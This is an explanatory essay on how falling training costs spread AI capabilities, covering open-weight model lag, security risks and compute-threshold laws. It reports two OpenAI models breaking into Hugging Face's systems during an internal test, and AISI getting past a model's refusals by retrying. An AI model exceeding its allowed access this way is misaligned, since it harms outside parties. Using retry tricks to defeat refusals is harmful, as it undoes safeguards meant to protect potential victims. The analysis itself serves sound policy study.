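A large training run uses ten thousand chips today, but reaching the same capability will take fewer each year. If software improves threefold a year, about 370 chips of the same kind will be enough in three years. By then, a developer that still has ten thousand will be training a much better model. Falling costs therefore help both small and large developers, and it isn't clear whether the gap between them will shrink.

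### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more developers afford any given capability. The performance effect gives every developer a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better software cuts the number of operations needed by two-thirds. The cost of the same capability then falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year, to about $24 million after the first year. If software improves tenfold a year instead, the cost falls by a factor of 14, to about $7 million.

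| Years from now | Cost if software improves 3-fold a year | Cost if software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $24 million | $7.1 million |
| 2 | $5.7 million | $510,000 |
| 3 | $1.35 million | $36,000 |

A developer that keeps spending $100 million gains by the same factor. At the slower rate, the model it trains after three years would have cost $7.4 billion to train at the start.

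Actual costs may fall more slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Chip rental prices also rose in 2026, and if hardware got no cheaper for three years, threefold software progress would only bring the cost down to $3.7 million. A newcomer also has to pay for experiments. If final runs take up the shares of compute spending that Denain and Wu found, a $1.35 million run implies a total of $6 million to $14 million.

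Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers: those that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. The table lists an illustrative budget for each group and when that group could train a model that costs $100 million today.

| Budget for one training run | Wait if costs fall 4.2-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 14-fold a year |
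|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | None |
| $1 million | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| $10,000 | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |

The model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everybody shares in better hardware and software. Both assumptions overstate how well followers do, because leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries to themselves. The model also assumes that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. This understates how fast capabilities spread, since a leader that publishes an AI model's weights gives everybody its capabilities at once.

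The value of a lead depends on the task. If a useful ability appears abruptly at a certain level of performance, only the leaders have it for a while. Followers catch up when performance has a ceiling. Programs could already recognise more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves results very little. In trading or a lawsuit, however, the side with a slightly better model can win most of the reward. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building AI into products that people already use.

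### Why diminishing returns might close the gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually almost disappear, even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that always has $1,000 for training. They measure performance by the loss in predicting text and use the scaling law

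L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training removes. Assuming that $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start, the removable loss is initially 0.85.

Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also starts with $1,000 but increases its spending about 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. With these rates, the formula gives the following results.

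| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's removable loss | Meek developer's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.201 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. After that, the leader's model has little loss left to remove, while the meek developer's loss keeps falling along the same curve. By year 15, the leader spends 200 million times as much as the meek developer, but its model predicts text only slightly better.

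The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of 0.057 from older research, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The conclusion also depends on whether loss measures anything that people care about. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, also rises and then falls, though it lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better. The number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, or about 13 at year 3 and 79 at year 15. The models become harder to tell apart, but 79 tokens is only a paragraph, so the remaining difference may not be negligible.

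Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little text consists of elementary arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text well. Their argument is also weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning or on artificial data, because such training can teach them things that imitating human text would not. Much of the recent progress at the frontier came from this kind of training.

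People who only use models may catch up faster. If a user pays a fixed price per token, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model they can afford grows ninefold a year. The compute needed for a well-balanced training run grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so a model nine times larger needs about 81 times the training compute. The leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user can soon afford to run the best model available. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, they found scores converging quickly with the best. But when they held model size constant, the gap seemed steady or growing, and they called those data inconclusive.

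### Why the answer depends on the measure

In 2026, Gundlach, Lynch, Thompson and two colleagues qualified the earlier argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that the meek eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, as long as their effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a test where no model can score above 100%, for example, the leader gets close to the limit and the others follow. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Raising compute from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP doubles its logarithm, but adds only a small fixed amount to the logarithm of that logarithm.

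The same models can get closer on one measure while moving further apart on another. Suppose a task has many steps and the model must get each one right. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the longest task the model completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. The error rates below are illustrative.

| | Leader today | Follower today | Leader later | Follower later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
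| Error per step | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Success on a 20-step task | 98% | 82% | 99.98% | 98% |
| Longest task at 50% success | 690 steps | 69 steps | 69,000 steps | 690 steps |

The gap on the 20-step task shrinks from 16 percentage points to 2, while the gap in task length grows a hundredfold. A customer with short tasks will soon be happy with the cheaper model, but one who wants to hand over a month of work will still pay for the leader's. Similarly, in chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so more computing power no longer matters to anyone who only wants to beat people, but it can still help one program beat another.

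The paper's simple account of errors predicts slower progress on long tasks than AI has made. Under the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. At the growth rates that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* assumes for leaders, effective compute grows about 11.4-fold a year, so the longest task AI can complete should double in length about every 22 months. METR's measurements show it doubling about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. Post-training and better use of tools may explain some of the difference, which is a reason to distrust precise dates for convergence.

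Even when scores converge, the delay before a follower matches a given capability can grow. In the paper's projection, a developer with a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed. The follower takes about five and a half years to achieve what the leader does in three, and almost eleven to achieve what the leader does in six, so the delay doubles from about two and a half years to five. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a growing delay would give governments more time to prepare for each one, though only a few developers would have the ability during that time.

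### When inference budgets grow too

A leader can also spend more on running its model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* considers two equally well-trained models, one with a faster-growing inference budget for each task. On tests with a maximum score, the gap still closes. One common technique is to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. The success rate from k attempts often follows

ln(success rate) = a × k^b

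where a and b are negative. If a is −1 and b is −0.5, 100 attempts succeed 90% of the time and 10,000 attempts succeed 99% of the time. A follower that can afford 10,000 attempts later on has little to envy in a leader with 100 million. METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but so far it has also shown sharply diminishing returns to inference compute.

The paper leaves open what happens when training and inference budgets for each task grow together, because nobody has a reliable scaling law that covers both. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues made the simple assumption that doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute. If so, the two budgets multiply and act like one larger budget. Scores with a maximum would still converge, but the leader would move ahead faster at first.

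A large inference budget also lets its owner do more tasks at once, which the paper leaves to future work as well. If two companies have equally good models but one has a hundred times as many chips, that company can do a hundred times as much work, whether answering customers, running experiments or searching software for weaknesses. Having equally good models would then do little to equalise their power, because there is no limit to the amount of work.

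### What the lag of open-weight models shows

Open-weight models are the best available test, since anyone can use them soon after release. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months. The average gap on its Capabilities Index was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11).

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule, under which Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies sometimes don't release their best models.

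A lag in months is also a poor guide to the size of the present gap. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 on the index used, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Computer security risks are more immediate, so they deserve separate figures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In one 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost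 seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked security knowledge or because it couldn't plan well enough. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Ability | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
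| General (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Security (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Security (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Security (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates do not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The two sets of security figures come from different tests, and the change in the general lag from three months to four is small compared with the effect of changing the rule.

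The figures are also a poor test of the meek-models theory, which is about developers with fixed budgets. DeepSeek has increased its training compute, and developers of open-weight models can learn from the leaders' outputs. But the figures show that open-weight developers have kept up in effective compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, an 8-point gap equals a factor of e^(8 ÷ 6.5), or about 3.4, in effective compute. If the leaders' effective compute had grown much faster than that of open-weight developers for several years, the gap should have widened well beyond that.

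### From the data centre to the home computer

An open-weight model can still be too big for its users' machines. If each weight is stored in 4 bits (half a byte), Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and would need 800 gigabytes, or ten H100s, before counting the memory for the text it is working on. At the rental price reported for November 2026, ten H100s cost about $30 an hour. A small company or a criminal group could easily pay that, but a hobbyist might not want to for long.

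In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Together with the lag of open-weight models, this suggests that after a company reaches a new level of performance, people with rented servers can typically use something similar about half a year later, and people with a good home computer can do so within about a year.

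The home-computer estimate predates the newest agents and may be too optimistic for them, because they may work for hours and read a great deal of text. A single graphics card also can't run thousands of copies of a model. Still, nobody else can see what the owner of a home computer asks a model to do.

### Who is endangered

The access effect mainly endangers people whom somebody already wants to harm. A criminal who lacked the skill to break into a hospital's computers may get it from a downloaded model. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a security task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. The attacks were also inexpensive. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

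Some dangerous models are already cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only 10^20 FLOP to train. That much computing would cost about $220 at the rate in the earlier cost example. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological programs could help someone develop a weapon. The scarce inputs in this field are data, expertise and laboratory equipment.

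The performance effect creates danger before a capability has spread. The largest developers will usually be the first to build a model that can do something dangerous, and they may not know it until after release. They can also cause harm by accident, without any criminal obtaining the model. According to ORF Middle East, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026.

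The performance effect can also concentrate power. If only one government or company can automate a kind of research, surveillance or persuasion, everyone else has to accept its terms or do without. This advantage could last a long time in fields where better performance is always more useful. In other fields, rivals will eventually catch up, but a temporary lead may be enough to win a war, dominate a market or change the rules.

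A third danger is that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced system. In that case, restraint by the leaders would not be enough. Even if every frontier company refused to deploy a kind of model it recognised as unsafe, falling costs mean that somebody with a smaller budget could build one later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that the effect of having many such models depends on how disasters happen. If one badly behaved system is enough to cause a disaster, the world is only as safe as its least safe model, but having many models may help if well-behaved ones can contain the others.

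### Does the head start protect anyone?

Pilz and colleagues hope leaders will use their advantage for defence. A company with the best model could find weaknesses in software and help repair them before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. It could also run more copies of its model than an attacker can afford. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which trusted organisations can learn to handle a powerful model before everybody has one. They warn that the same window lets a small group accumulate power.

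In computer security, AISI estimates that open-weight models currently trail the leading models by four to seven months. In April 2026, it recorded some of the largest jumps in capability it had seen, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied to those models, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict this. A large jump might take longer to copy than the steadier progress before it.

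Six months is long enough for a large software company to repair its most important products, but it may not be enough for a hospital to replace old machines or for millions of people to install updates. Repairs can even help attackers, because a published fix shows where the weakness was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Such attacks exploit the few days or weeks between publishing a fix and installing it, and the lag between open and closed models does not lengthen that period.

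Defenders also need access to the leading models. ORF Middle East reports that American companies limit the most capable security models to a few hundred approved organisations. Everyone else benefits from the head start only if an approved organisation happens to repair the software they use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that such systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

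In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an admission that nobody can keep these capabilities from malicious users any longer. Even if that is true of what open-weight models can already do, delaying the next capability may still be useful. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at security tasks than the strongest closed American models.

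Defence looks less promising in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. A cure also needs trials and manufacturing, which more inference compute cannot replace. Other defences have drawbacks too. A system that protects people from AI-written manipulation, for example, might have to read their private messages.

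At present, releasing weights shortens the window much more than falling training costs do. In the example above, a group with $1 million would wait 1.7 to 3.2 years to train its own copy of a $100 million model. With a similar open-weight model, it waits about half a year and pays nothing for training. A leader that delays publishing its weights therefore gains more time than one that only keeps its training methods secret, provided its competitors also delay publishing theirs.

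### Laws that use training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers have tried to identify the riskiest models by their training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that also planned the public cloud CalCompute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

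Sastry and colleagues provide much of the case for regulating AI through compute. Large clusters are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, operations are easy to count, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but they can only test for dangerous abilities afterwards. A high compute threshold spares universities and small companies the paperwork. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone and review their controls regularly.

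In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the company Cohere's research lab, argues that these thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often beat larger ones because of better data or training methods, and a model can improve after training through tools or more inference compute. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them as models change and combining them with other measures of risk.

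Estimates by Epoch AI since then support her. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

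DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than GPT-4 but falls below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. The last three models are about equally capable, yet Grok 4 exceeds both thresholds, GPT-5 only the European one, and Kimi K2.5 neither. Kimi K2.5 is also the only one of the three with open weights, so its developer has the least control over how people use it.

Better software makes this worse every year. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, exactly what a certain capability takes when the law comes into force. Three years later, the capability takes 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if software has improved threefold a year, or 10^22 if it has improved tenfold. A developer can then reproduce it well below the threshold, so the law misses more of the kind of model that prompted it. Meanwhile, the law covers more companies and more ordinary models as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. If hardware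 gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, a 10^25 FLOP run that costs $22 million now will cost about $4 million in five years.

Lowering the threshold would not work for long. If software improved threefold a year, lawmakers would have to reduce the threshold from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^22 after five years to keep covering the same capability. That would cover training runs costing about $90,000 at today's prices. If software improved tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^20, the size of AlphaFold's training. A run of that size would cost about $220 at today's prices, and inspectors cannot monitor everyone who can afford one.

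Raising the threshold as the frontier advances is more practical, but it changes the threshold's purpose to identifying who is likely to reach a new capability first. Compute is a good measure for that purpose, which fits the argument by Pilz and colleagues that the largest developers deserve the closest scrutiny. Using the threshold this way would also give governments early warning of what smaller developers will be able to do later.

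Both laws allow some adjustment. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California requires its technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But applying a compute threshold requires counting the operations correctly. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The EU also counts post-training and producing artificial data, which would put the model over the threshold if they added only about 3% to that total.

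Once a capability is cheap, governments have to look for other controls. Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms or new research findings, though these are much easier to copy than chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting the physical inputs a person needs to cause harm. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen each request for dangerous sequences, no matter which model helped design them or how little that model cost to train.
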